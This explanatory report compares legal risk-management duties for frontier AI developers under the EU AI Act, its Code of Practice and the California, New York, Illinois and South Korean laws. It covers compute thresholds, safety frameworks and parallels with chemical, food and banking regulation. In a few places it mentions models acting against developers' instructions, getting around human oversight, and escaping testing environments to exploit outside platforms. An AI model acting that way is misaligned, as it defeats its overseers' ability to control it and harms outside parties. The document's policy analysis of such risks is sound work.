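# Legal risk-management duties for frontier AI developers

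## What a legal duty to manage risk is and where it comes from

A legal duty to manage risk obliges a company to look for ways its activity could cause serious harm, decide how much of that risk is acceptable, reduce the rest, and keep records that an authority can check. A company can breach the duty by failing to do this work even if no harm follows, whereas liability law usually applies only once an injured person brings a claim. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) describes this kind of risk regulation as two steps, assessing the risk on the best scientific evidence and then choosing how to deal with it. Chemical plants, food processors and banks have worked under such duties for decades. The European Union and several US states have now imposed them on the companies that train the most capable AI models.

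Policymakers call these systems frontier models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) classes them as foundation models, which are general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can then support many different applications. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time, so which models qualify changes as newer ones arrive. The laws identify them mainly by the computing power used in training. The developer, which EU law calls the "provider", is the company that trains the model. The examples the report gave in March 2025 came from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI.

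The laws target rare but very large harms. A model might help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or carry out a cyberattack on a power grid. Developers might also lose control of a model, so that it acts against their instructions and they cannot readily stop it. The EU rules also cover large-scale manipulation of people. Bommasani and colleagues warn that powerful AI without proper safeguards could cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm, and note that experts disagree about how likely this is. That disagreement shapes the law, because legislators cannot estimate the risk from past accidents as road-safety regulators can.

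### Hazard, risk and the risk-management cycle

A hazard is anything that could cause harm. Risk is a combination of how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. A tank of chlorine is a hazard anywhere, but the risk is far greater beside a school than in a desert. Adding a second valve lowers the risk, though the chlorine is just as poisonous. Risk management means finding hazards and then removing the risk or reducing it to an acceptable level.

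The usual description of that work comes from ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general risk-management standard (current edition 2018). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses the standard's stages to sort the difficulties that frontier AI raises. A water company with a chlorine tank would go through the stages roughly as follows (the figures are invented).

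1. *Context.* The company decides what the exercise covers: the tank, the pipes, the delivery lorry, the houses over the fence. It also fixes its criterion. The chance of a release that reaches the houses must stay below one in 10,000 a year.
2. *Identification.* Engineers list what could go wrong. A valve could corrode, a driver could connect the wrong hose, the river could flood the site.
3. *Analysis.* They estimate how likely each event is and what would follow. They put the valve failure at one in 1,000 a year and expect a release to send ten neighbours to hospital.
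4. *Evaluation.* They compare the estimate with the criterion. The valve is ten times over the limit.
5. *Treatment.* The company fits a second, automatic valve that fails to close one time in a hundred. The chance of a release falls to one in 100,000 a year, provided that the two valves do not fail for the same reason.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after treatment. The company records all this, consults the people it affects, and repeats the process when something changes, such as when new houses are built closer to the fence. The order of the stages matters because a company that has already seen the risk estimate can always set its limit just above that estimate.

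ISO 31000 is meant for any organisation and any kind of uncertainty, so it defines risk very broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. This includes good outcomes, such as a fall in the price of chlorine, as well as bad ones. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, defines risk more narrowly, as the probability and severity of harm, and the EU AI Act's definition is nearly the same.

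The difference shows up in the last stage of the cycle, where ISO 31000 allows a company to treat a risk by passing it to someone else or by accepting it. Ziosi and colleagues leave out both options and use "mitigation" to mean only measures that make harm less likely or less severe. Insurance protects the water company's finances but doesn't prevent damage to the neighbours' lungs, so the narrower meaning is the right one for a law meant to protect the public.

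### Three ways to regulate

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides an organisation's activity into planning, acting and output, and sorts regulation by the stage it targets. A legislator worried about the chlorine tank could choose among three types. Technology-based regulation prescribes the means, such as a double-walled tank and a certain type of valve. Performance-based regulation prescribes the result, such as a maximum level of chlorine in the air at the fence, and leaves the company to work out how to achieve it. Management-based regulation requires the company to analyse its own hazards, write a plan to control them, train its staff and correct what goes wrong.

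In their account, the best choice among these depends on what the regulator can easily find out. If firms operate in similar ways and their technology is stable, the regulator can study it once and specify the right equipment. If the regulator can measure the harmful output, it can set a limit and let firms find the least costly way to meet it. Sometimes neither condition holds, and the firm knows far more than the regulator about what could go wrong and how to prevent it. A management duty is meant to put that knowledge to public use. It also makes firms search for hazards they had no commercial reason to look for.

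American meat inspection shows how such a duty works. Inspectors used to rely on sight and smell, which do not reveal microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to adopt a system called HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points). A plant charts its process from the moment the food arrives and marks the points at which it can remove or reduce a hazard. For each point it sets its own limit, decides how often to check it, and writes down what it will do when a reading goes past the limit. Government inspectors do not approve the plan in advance, but they can read it, go through the records and take their own samples. A plant breaks the law if its plan is inadequate, and also if it ships contaminated meat.

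Other management duties are much weaker. As Coglianese and Lazer describe it, the Massachusetts Toxic Use Reduction Act required firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to analyse that use and write a plan to reduce it. A planner authorised by the state had to certify the plan, but the firm did not have to carry it out, and the public could not see it. For Coglianese and Lazer, the most significant choice in designing such laws is whether to require a plan, its execution, or both.

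### Why frontier AI laws took the third way

Two scholarly works explain the reasoning behind the choice most clearly, though neither records what legislators had in mind. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) makes the case for AI in general. They argue that regulation works by generalising, so it needs a fairly stable class of things that cause reasonably well-understood problems. AI systems differ in their design, training data and uses, and they often change quickly. A ban on racial variables in algorithms, for example, can fail to prevent discrimination because a model can produce the same discrimination through postcodes, which correlate with race. A blunt ban may even keep developers from finding and fixing the bias. Requiring particular results is also hard, because for a general-purpose model the regulator would have to define and monitor unacceptable outputs across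 uses that nobody can list in advance.

Their title contrasts a road barrier, which protects drivers unattended, with a dog's leash, which works only while someone holds the other end. They still accept some fixed rules. A regulation could require a chatbot to give a crisis line number when a user asks how to harm himself, but the developer would still need a wider system to catch dangers the rules don't cover. They also cite reductions in toxic air pollution and foodborne illness under earlier rules that required planning.

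This argument needs some adjustment for frontier developers. Much of the older case for management duties rested on the variety among firms. A wastewater works and a drug factory, for example, both handle dangerous chemicals but otherwise have little in common. There are few frontier developers, and they train broadly similar models in broadly similar ways. A fixed technical rule fails here because the technology changes quickly and the models have a wide range of uses. If the methods of making a model safe ever became settled, the case for prescribing them would be much stronger.

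Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, expect something like that to happen. They ask how precisely the law should word a duty, from a broad principle (reduce risk to an acceptable level) to a specific rule (follow this test protocol). This is separate from Coglianese and Lazer's division, since a management duty can be vague or exact. Rules give companies certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. They therefore recommend starting mostly with principles, under close supervision, and moving towards rules as good practice emerges.

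Schuett and colleagues give the example of training models to refuse harmful requests. Much of that work relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers steer its training. By 2024, some research suggested that intervening directly on the model's internal representations might work better. A law that specified the older technique would have tied developers to it. Schuett and colleagues accept specific rules now where the content of a duty is already clear, as with the categories of information that developers should report about their models.

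Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions on which their advice depends, and a more rule-heavy approach might be better if these are wrong. They assume that developers are best placed to improve safety practices but have incentives that diverge from the public interest. They also assume that regulators, with limited expertise and information, can still judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. This last assumption seems the most fragile, because an official who does not know what a good test for dangerous capabilities looks like will struggle to judge the developer's test. They respond that governments must urgently build expertise, and suggest that some regulators might even work permanently in the developers' offices. Without that expertise, a management duty amounts to trusting the firm's own account. Coglianese and Lazer gave a similar warning about management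 duties in general, that unless the regulator can make firms build public goals into their planning, firms will probably not carry out costly plans in ways that serve those goals.

### The regimes that AI law borrows from

Product-safety law applies to the sale of products. Before putting machinery or toys on the EU market, a manufacturer must assess them against legal safety requirements, document the assessment and apply the CE mark. Manufacturers can assess many products themselves, but an independent body must first examine riskier ones, such as pacemakers. If a dangerous product still reaches the market, national authorities can order its withdrawal or recall. This approach suits products with a known purpose. Coglianese and Crum point out that the performance test for other brakes can reasonably apply to an AI-assisted braking system. No equivalent test exists for a model that writes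 software, answers medical questions and drafts letters. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023), an analysis of the draft EU AI Act, identified this versatility as a specific difficulty in extending product-safety principles to AI.

Financial regulation attaches to the firm. A bank is supervised from the time it obtains its licence until it stops doing business, whatever it sells. Supervisors read its regular returns, examine its books and controls, and test how it would cope with a crisis. They can make it hold more capital, restrict its business or, as a last resort, withdraw its licence. *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (AI Frontiers, 2025) says that financial institutions give each type of risk to one person, who must keep up with new threats, and that these risk owners meet regularly as a committee. The commentary recommends the same arrangement to AI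 developers because the risks of AI also change fast. The comparison is weaker on who gets hurt. A bank's losses fall first on its own shareholders, so they have some reason to want what the supervisor wants. If a terrorist builds a weapon with the help of a model, the harm falls on people who have nothing to do with the developer.

Environmental and industrial-hazard law applies to a site or a release, often only above a set quantity. After the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal killed more than 2,000 people, US regulators looked for new ways to prevent chemical disasters. In 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted a rule that covers firms holding more than a stated amount of listed chemicals. As Coglianese and Lazer described it in 2003, a firm had to analyse what could go wrong in each process and rank the processes by factors such as the number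 of workers in danger and any earlier incidents. It then had to write operating procedures, certify them every year and arrange an audit every three years.

The Environmental Protection Agency runs a parallel scheme to protect people who live near the facilities. Its inspectors can arrive unannounced to check whether a firm's plan meets the rule and whether the firm is following it. Both agencies can fine firms that fall short. Environmental regulators also have long experience of acting before the science is complete. The EU treaties base environmental policy on the precautionary principle, which lets authorities respond to a plausible threat of serious harm without waiting for full proof. Regulators of frontier AI usually face threats that are plausible but not fully proven.

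### The case against arguing by analogy, and the reply

Borrowing from these regimes relies on analogy, which has critics, many of whom object to comparing AI with nuclear technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, and she sets out the objections before disputing them. Critics argue that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. Inspectors can track uranium because it is a physical material, but software is hard to detect. Private companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from early on. Governments also don't agree on AI's dangers as they did on nuclear dangers after Hiroshima. If a nuclear rule worked because of features that AI lacks, its success is no reason to expect a similar rule to work for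 AI.

Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close likeness, because we can also learn from failures. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, collapsed partly because the Soviet Union thought it would cement American dominance. A similar AI treaty would invite the same suspicion. The point about diplomacy is fair, but the review is weaker evidence that the analogy is sound, because Hatz included only works that already used the nuclear case to make recommendations about AI. Authors who had dismissed the comparison had little reason to write such a work.

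Domestic law can borrow parts of existing regimes without copying any of them whole. Some works in Hatz's review propose that private auditors check a developer's governance and security under public oversight, while a public body keeps the safety-critical tests of models. The AI Frontiers commentary matches each trait of AI risk with a field to learn from: finance for speed, cybersecurity for hostile users, general corporate risk management for breadth, and environmental assessment for harm to outsiders. It rules out nuclear power as a model because nuclear technology changes slowly. Several researchers in Hatz's review still draw on nuclear power for risk management inside the company, government oversight, liability and incident reporting. *Affirmative Safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) takes from it the principle that a developer must show that certain risks are below a limit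 set in advance. Both positions are tenable, since that principle does not depend on how fast reactors change.

A rule element borrowed from another regime can depend on information that is available only in that regime. The OSHA rule requires a firm to rank its processes partly by their operating history, and a chemical plant may have decades of it. A new frontier model has none on the day of its release, so a developer that adopts this kind of hazard analysis has to rank its risks using other evidence.

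## Which developers and models the duties cover, and from when

The European Union, South Korea and three US states have passed laws that require frontier developers to manage risk. All five measure the computing used to train a model in operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. The EU sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and the other four set theirs ten times higher.

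| Law | What brings a developer in | When the duties start |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 55 | A general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities", presumed above 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the European Commission | 2 August 2025. Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| California SB 53 | A model above 10²⁶ operations. Extra duties if group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year | 1 January 2026 |
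| New York RAISE Act | Same figures as California | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same figures as California | Disclosure statement from 1 January 2027. Safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | A system at or above 10²⁶ operations that meets further conditions | 22 January 2026 |

The EU figure only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities, which the AI Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the figure, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the figure, based on factors such as its test results and number of users. Article 55 requires the developer of a presumed or designated model to test it, assess and reduce systemic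 risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of its capabilities. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue exceeds the statute's threshold, must also write and follow a safety framework and publish summaries of its risk assessments. The statute's civil penalties also apply only to large developers, so a company with billions from investors but no revenue yet could train a frontier model, ignore its duties and face no fine under the statute.

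New York and Illinois adopted most of this, and the three laws have nearly identical definitions, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. New York's amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state and exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities there. It also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York until it has filed a statement listing its owners, offices and contacts.

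Illinois has a similar filing rule, and it alone requires a yearly independent audit. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a company that becomes a large developer after the start of 2028 gets a further 90 days before the audit duty applies.

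South Korea's Act leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10²⁶ operations. To be covered, a system must also use the most advanced technology and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or fundamental rights. Few systems may meet all of these conditions.

### The status of the EU Code

Article 55 is short and general. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Its Safety and Security chapter is for models with systemic risk, while its other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, cover general-purpose models more widely. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, endorsed the Code as an adequate way to show compliance.

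Signing the Code is voluntary, and Article 55 binds developers whether or not they sign. A developer that signs can rely on the Code to demonstrate that it meets Article 55. One that doesn't must satisfy the Commission by some other adequate means and can expect more requests for information. Signing doesn't create a formal presumption of compliance, which the AI Act reserves for harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

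Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers were not on the Commission's first list of signatories. The list mostly shows how a developer will prove compliance, not whether the law applies to it.

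### Tonnes, assets and product classes

The older regimes also need a rule for deciding whom to cover, and industrial-hazard law uses quantities. Under the EU's Seveso Directive, a site with 10 tonnes of chlorine must have a policy for preventing major accidents, and a site with 25 tonnes must also write a full safety report. The US Environmental Protection Agency's Risk Management Program applies from 2,500 pounds, or a little over one tonne, in a single process. The EU's lower threshold is nearly nine times the US one, so a good deal of judgment went into setting them. Still, engineers know how poisonous chlorine is and can estimate how far a cloud of it would drift, while nobody can make a comparable calculation for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations.

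Seveso can also cover a site that holds several substances, each below its own limit. The operator divides the quantity of each substance by its limit and adds the fractions. Seveso covers the site if the total is one or more. For example, a site with 6 tonnes of chlorine (limit 10) and 25 tonnes of ammonia (limit 50) is covered because 0.6 plus 0.5 is 1.1. The state AI laws count all the computing used to train a model, including later fine-tuning, but they don't add up computing across models. A developer with five models trained on 8 × 10²⁵ operations each has no frontier model under California law, even if it runs all five together.

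Bank regulators use both size thresholds and designation. Since 2018, US law has automatically applied its stricter standards to banks with at least $250 billion in assets, and the Federal Reserve can extend them to banks with $100 billion or more. For the largest international banks, the Financial Stability Board publishes a yearly list based on a score. Size makes up a fifth of the score, and the rest depends on a bank's links to other institutions, how easily others could replace its services, its complexity and its cross-border business.

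A size threshold alone can miss an important case. Silicon Valley Bank was below the threshold, with about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. When it failed the following March, US authorities feared that the panic would spread and protected even deposits above the insured limit. Like bank regulation, the EU AI Act combines a numerical threshold with a power to designate. California has only the threshold, so covering a dangerous model that falls below it would require new legislation.

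Product law generally classifies goods by their intended purpose, and the AI Act does the same for AI systems with a specific purpose, such as screening job applicants. Frontier models have too many uses to be classified this way.

### Two meanings of systemic risk

The AI Act also shares the term "systemic risk" with bank regulation, but uses it differently. In finance, systemic risk is the danger that one failure will spread. When a bank collapses and cannot repay its lenders, they run short of money, and frightened depositors withdraw their money from other banks. Much of the danger comes from the bank's connections to other institutions, so a bank with the same losses but few connections would do less damage.

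Article 3 of the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the businesses that build on the model and their customers.

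Two invented cases show how systemic risk under the AI Act differs from systemic risk in banking. In the first, a small company releases a model that gives expert help in making a pathogen. The model could pose a systemic risk under the Act even though no other business depends on the company and its bankruptcy would do no wider damage. In the second, half of Europe's hospitals use a fairly ordinary model to schedule operations, and one faulty update halts operations at all of them on the same morning. A bank supervisor would recognise this as a systemic risk, but it fits the Act's definition badly because the harm does not come from an unusually advanced capability. The Commission does, however, consider the number of business users when it designates models.

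This limits what AI law can borrow from finance. Capital buffers and plans for an orderly bankruptcy help contain the damage when a bank fails, but they would not stop a model from helping someone make a weapon. Supervision of a company's controls is easier to apply to AI.

California's law covers "catastrophic risk", a narrower category than the EU's "systemic risk". A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. Large-scale manipulation that slowly distorts public debate might count as a systemic risk under EU law but would be very hard to fit into California's definition.

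### How well computing power tracks danger

The appeal of a computing threshold is that a developer can work out in advance whether it will cross it. For language models of the usual design, a rule of thumb gives

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the token and about four more to calculate how the parameter should change. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁵ operations, which is the EU's threshold.

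Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year from January 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how complicated the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A threshold based on training compute is simple, and developers can estimate before training whether they will cross it. Outsiders can't observe a training run directly, but chip purchases and cloud bills provide some evidence of how much compute it used. A test of dangerous capabilities would measure the risks the law addresses more directly, but nobody can run it before the model is trained.

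Computing is a much weaker measure of danger. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. DeepSeek then built a reasoning model, R1, on V3, and in January 2025 reported that R1 scored close to OpenAI's o1, then among the leading models, on several mathematics and coding tests.

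Training methods also improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace held, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. A fixed threshold would gradually stop covering models as capable as those it was meant to cover. It would also cover more and more models that are ordinary for their time, as developers spend more on training. A training threshold also ignores the computing a model uses to answer a question, which can make the same model considerably more capable.

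The California legislature recognized part of this problem in SB 53, finding that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be needed. The Department of Technology can recommend changes to the definitions, but only the legislature can make them. In the EU, the Commission can amend the threshold itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the Parliament or the Council can block.

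These faults matter less if the threshold decides only who must investigate. A developer above the threshold has to find out whether its model is dangerous, and what it finds should determine the safeguards. Falling below the threshold is a poor reason to assume that a model is safe. Bommasani and colleagues took a similar view. They found computing the most attractive of the cost-based thresholds but thought it was best combined with other measures.

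### Regulating the company instead

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) proposes instead that the duties fall on the large companies that develop frontier AI, using a trigger such as a company's yearly spending on AI research and development. Like a bank supervisor, an AI regulator would look at the whole company, including how it runs its research, guards its models and uses unreleased systems.

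The proposal addresses several of the faults above. A company cannot avoid the duties by splitting its work among five smaller models or by shifting computing from training models to running them. Many of the risks also depend more on the company than on any one model. For instance, a thief who gets into the company's network may be able to copy every model on it. A spending threshold would exempt most start-ups and university laboratories, which could not afford a compliance department.

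But spending doesn't measure danger either. A large company may spend heavily on AI that recommends films, while a small one trains a model with unusual skill in biology. A spending threshold could also miss a cheap model built from a rival's published work. Bommasani and colleagues thought thresholds based on general features of a developer were mostly undesirable at the time. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, someone would still have to decide which of the company's models need the most demanding tests.

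The strongest version would probably use both tests. The company's resources would determine whether it needs a permanent risk-management system, and the model's features would determine what that system must examine. The three state laws already do this in part through their revenue thresholds, which count affiliates so that a group can't avoid the duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. Revenue is an odd choice, though, because a laboratory can do dangerous research for years before it sells much. The question is still open in California. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists the choice of companies among the decisions that will shape how the state manages risk for years.

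### When the duty begins

EU product law mainly takes effect when a manufacturer first supplies a product to the market. Site law starts earlier, because a full tank of chlorine endangers the neighbours whether or not the company ever sells any. Under the Risk Management Program, a new facility must comply by the date a listed chemical is first present above the threshold in a process. Seveso requires the operator to notify the authorities before construction or operation begins.

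A frontier model may need both kinds of rule. Customers use it as a product, but the developer's own staff may first use it for months to write software, run experiments and help build the next model, and it can do harm during that time. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

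The EU Act follows product law in excluding research, testing and development before a model reaches the market (Article 2). Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. However, the recital also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A recital can guide a court but cannot create a duty by itself.

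Suppose a developer trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, has not offered it in the EU and uses it only to write code for a successor. On the most natural reading of Article 2, Article 55 does not yet apply to the model. If the developer later puts it on the EU market, the developer must assess risks that stem from the model's development as well as its use, but by then the period of purely internal use is over.

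The Code goes further, committing its signatories to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life cycle, including development before release, with lighter evaluations at set points. These evaluations let a developer act on a bad result while training is still under way. However, the Code cannot expand the duties in the Act, so if a signatory never puts the model on the market, the Commission would have difficulty showing that a missed test during training breached Article 55.

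SB 53 is closer to site law. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a model for which it intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations. A large developer's safety framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its safeguards when deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those internal risks. In New York, the state's office has to agree to the schedule.

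The Act does not define "extensively", so the developer makes the first judgment on cases between a week of testing by ten engineers, which presumably falls short, and daily reliance by a thousand, which presumably qualifies. A chemical firm has less room to argue about whether it is covered, because it can weigh its chlorine. Even so, California's law covers a period of development that the EU Act largely does not. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists controls on internal deployment and training among ten gaps that UK regulation should fill.

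### Changes under discussion

California may soon extend its rules further into the development stage. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from state agencies and a panel of four experts. Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. If legislators took "all" literally, the standards would cover developers whose models are trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successor without human input.

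Developers would also have to disclose how much computing they devote to automating AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This would be a useful addition to the existing trigger because a company's use of AI to build AI could become a reason for scrutiny even when no single training run is unusually large.

None of this is law. Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

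Congress has not passed a comparable law. Tam's *United States* describes bipartisan bills that would require independent audits, incident reports, pre-release evaluations and ways to shut down dangerous systems. For now the administration relies mostly on voluntary measures, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which adds no legal duties for developers.

The November elections improved the prospects for a federal law without making one likely. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Wiblin expects narrower measures, such as whistleblower protections, to have a better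 chance.

Federal action could also remove existing duties. In December 2025 the White House issued Executive Order 14365, which seeks a national framework and fewer burdensome state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but the administration can challenge one in court. The accounting firm KPMG found it unclear whether the administration would challenge the California, New York or Illinois laws. Congress could also override them by statute, which is called pre-emption. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

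Some developers want a single national rule, but they would base it on different texts. OpenAI has endorsed the shared framework of the three state laws as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Anthropic has drafted its own federal bill. The details of any pre-emption clause will matter as much as the new duties. If Congress displaced the state laws and regulated only the release of models, developers would no longer have to report to California on the risks of models they use internally.

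## The written safety framework and its legal force

A safety framework is a document that sets out how a developer will identify, assess and respond to severe risks. The first frameworks were voluntary. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised governments that they would publish them, and twelve of the companies had done so by late 2025. Frameworks have since become central to the law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, compared nine state bills, codes and voluntary schemes and found that all of them required a framework. It also found that the state bills that stayed close to existing industry practice had passed, while stricter ones had failed.

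California punishes a company for breaking its own safety framework but sets almost no standard for what the framework must contain. The EU's Code sets a fairly high standard for the contents, but companies choose whether to sign it.

### What the framework must contain

California's list is in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the part of SB 53 that creates the duty. A large frontier developer must describe how it approaches ten subjects:

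1. using national standards, international standards and industry best practice
2. setting and checking thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
3. applying safeguards on the basis of those checks
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new public report
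7. protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. governing itself so that all of this happens
10. managing the risk from its own internal use of models, including models that get around oversight

The statute names the subjects but sets no minimum standard for any of them. A developer sets its own thresholds under the second, and could arguably comply with the fifth by explaining that it seldom uses third parties. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

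Under Commitment 1 of the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), a signatory's framework must name the trigger points at which the signatory will run quick tests during a model's life, and explain why it chose them. A signatory training a model that may become useful to someone making a biological weapon might, for example, test it after every doubling of training compute or before giving a new group of staff access. The framework must also define risk tiers, which are levels of capability fixed in advance, and outline the safeguards that each tier would require.

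The signatory must then forecast when it will have a model beyond the highest tier its models have reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on forecasts made jointly with other companies, but it must state its assumptions. This is one of the more useful items in the Code because it lets readers of the framework check whether safeguards will be ready in time. If a company expects to reach the next tier in nine months but its planned safeguards will take eighteen months to build, readers can see that they will be late. California does not require such a forecast.

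The framework must also describe who in the company is responsible for what, whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to proceed, and how the company will update the framework. The signatory must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about its model, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. It then has five business days to give the EU AI Office an unredacted copy. In California, the public can read a developer's framework, but the developer can redact trade secrets and security details as long as it describes what kind of information it removed and keeps the full text for five years.

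Both regimes require the developer to review its framework at least once a year. California adds only that the developer must update it "as appropriate". The Code requires the signatory to check whether the framework suits the models it expects to build over the next twelve months, and to list every time it failed to follow the framework, with reasons. The signatory must carry out the review earlier if it has grounds to think that the framework no longer works, such as a near miss involving a similar model at another company. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has written a template that follows the Code, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), so a smaller developer does not have to write a framework from scratch.

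### How a company's own text becomes binding

Before 2026, a company that broke a safety promise risked embarrassment and perhaps a claim that it had misled consumers. SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. Its penalty clause (reproduced in AGORA) lists failure to comply with "its own frontier AI framework" as a violation. The commitments in a company's framework can therefore bind it like a regulation that applies only to that company.

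The legal force of a written safety framework depends on how precisely its commitments are worded. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after the deadline in its voluntary policy, which required testing every three months. It considered the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months. If the same deadline had been part of a framework under SB 53, the delay would have been a violation, although the penalty would probably have been small because it depends on severity. A rival that had promised to test "as appropriate" could have waited a year without violating its framework. The law thus gives companies, especially the most careful ones, a reason to write vague commitments.

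SB 53's ban on misleading statements partly makes up for this, because it also covers large developers' claims about whether they are following their own frameworks. The ban applies to press releases and interviews as well as the framework, so a company that promised almost nothing can still break the law by overstating what it did. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable under the circumstances.

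It can also be unclear which document the law enforces. Anthropic has had a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, and in December 2025 it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53. The current version of the scaling policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), states that the company deals with SB 53 in separate documents. On the company's reading, then, the Attorney General could sue over a breach of the compliance framework but not of the scaling policy.

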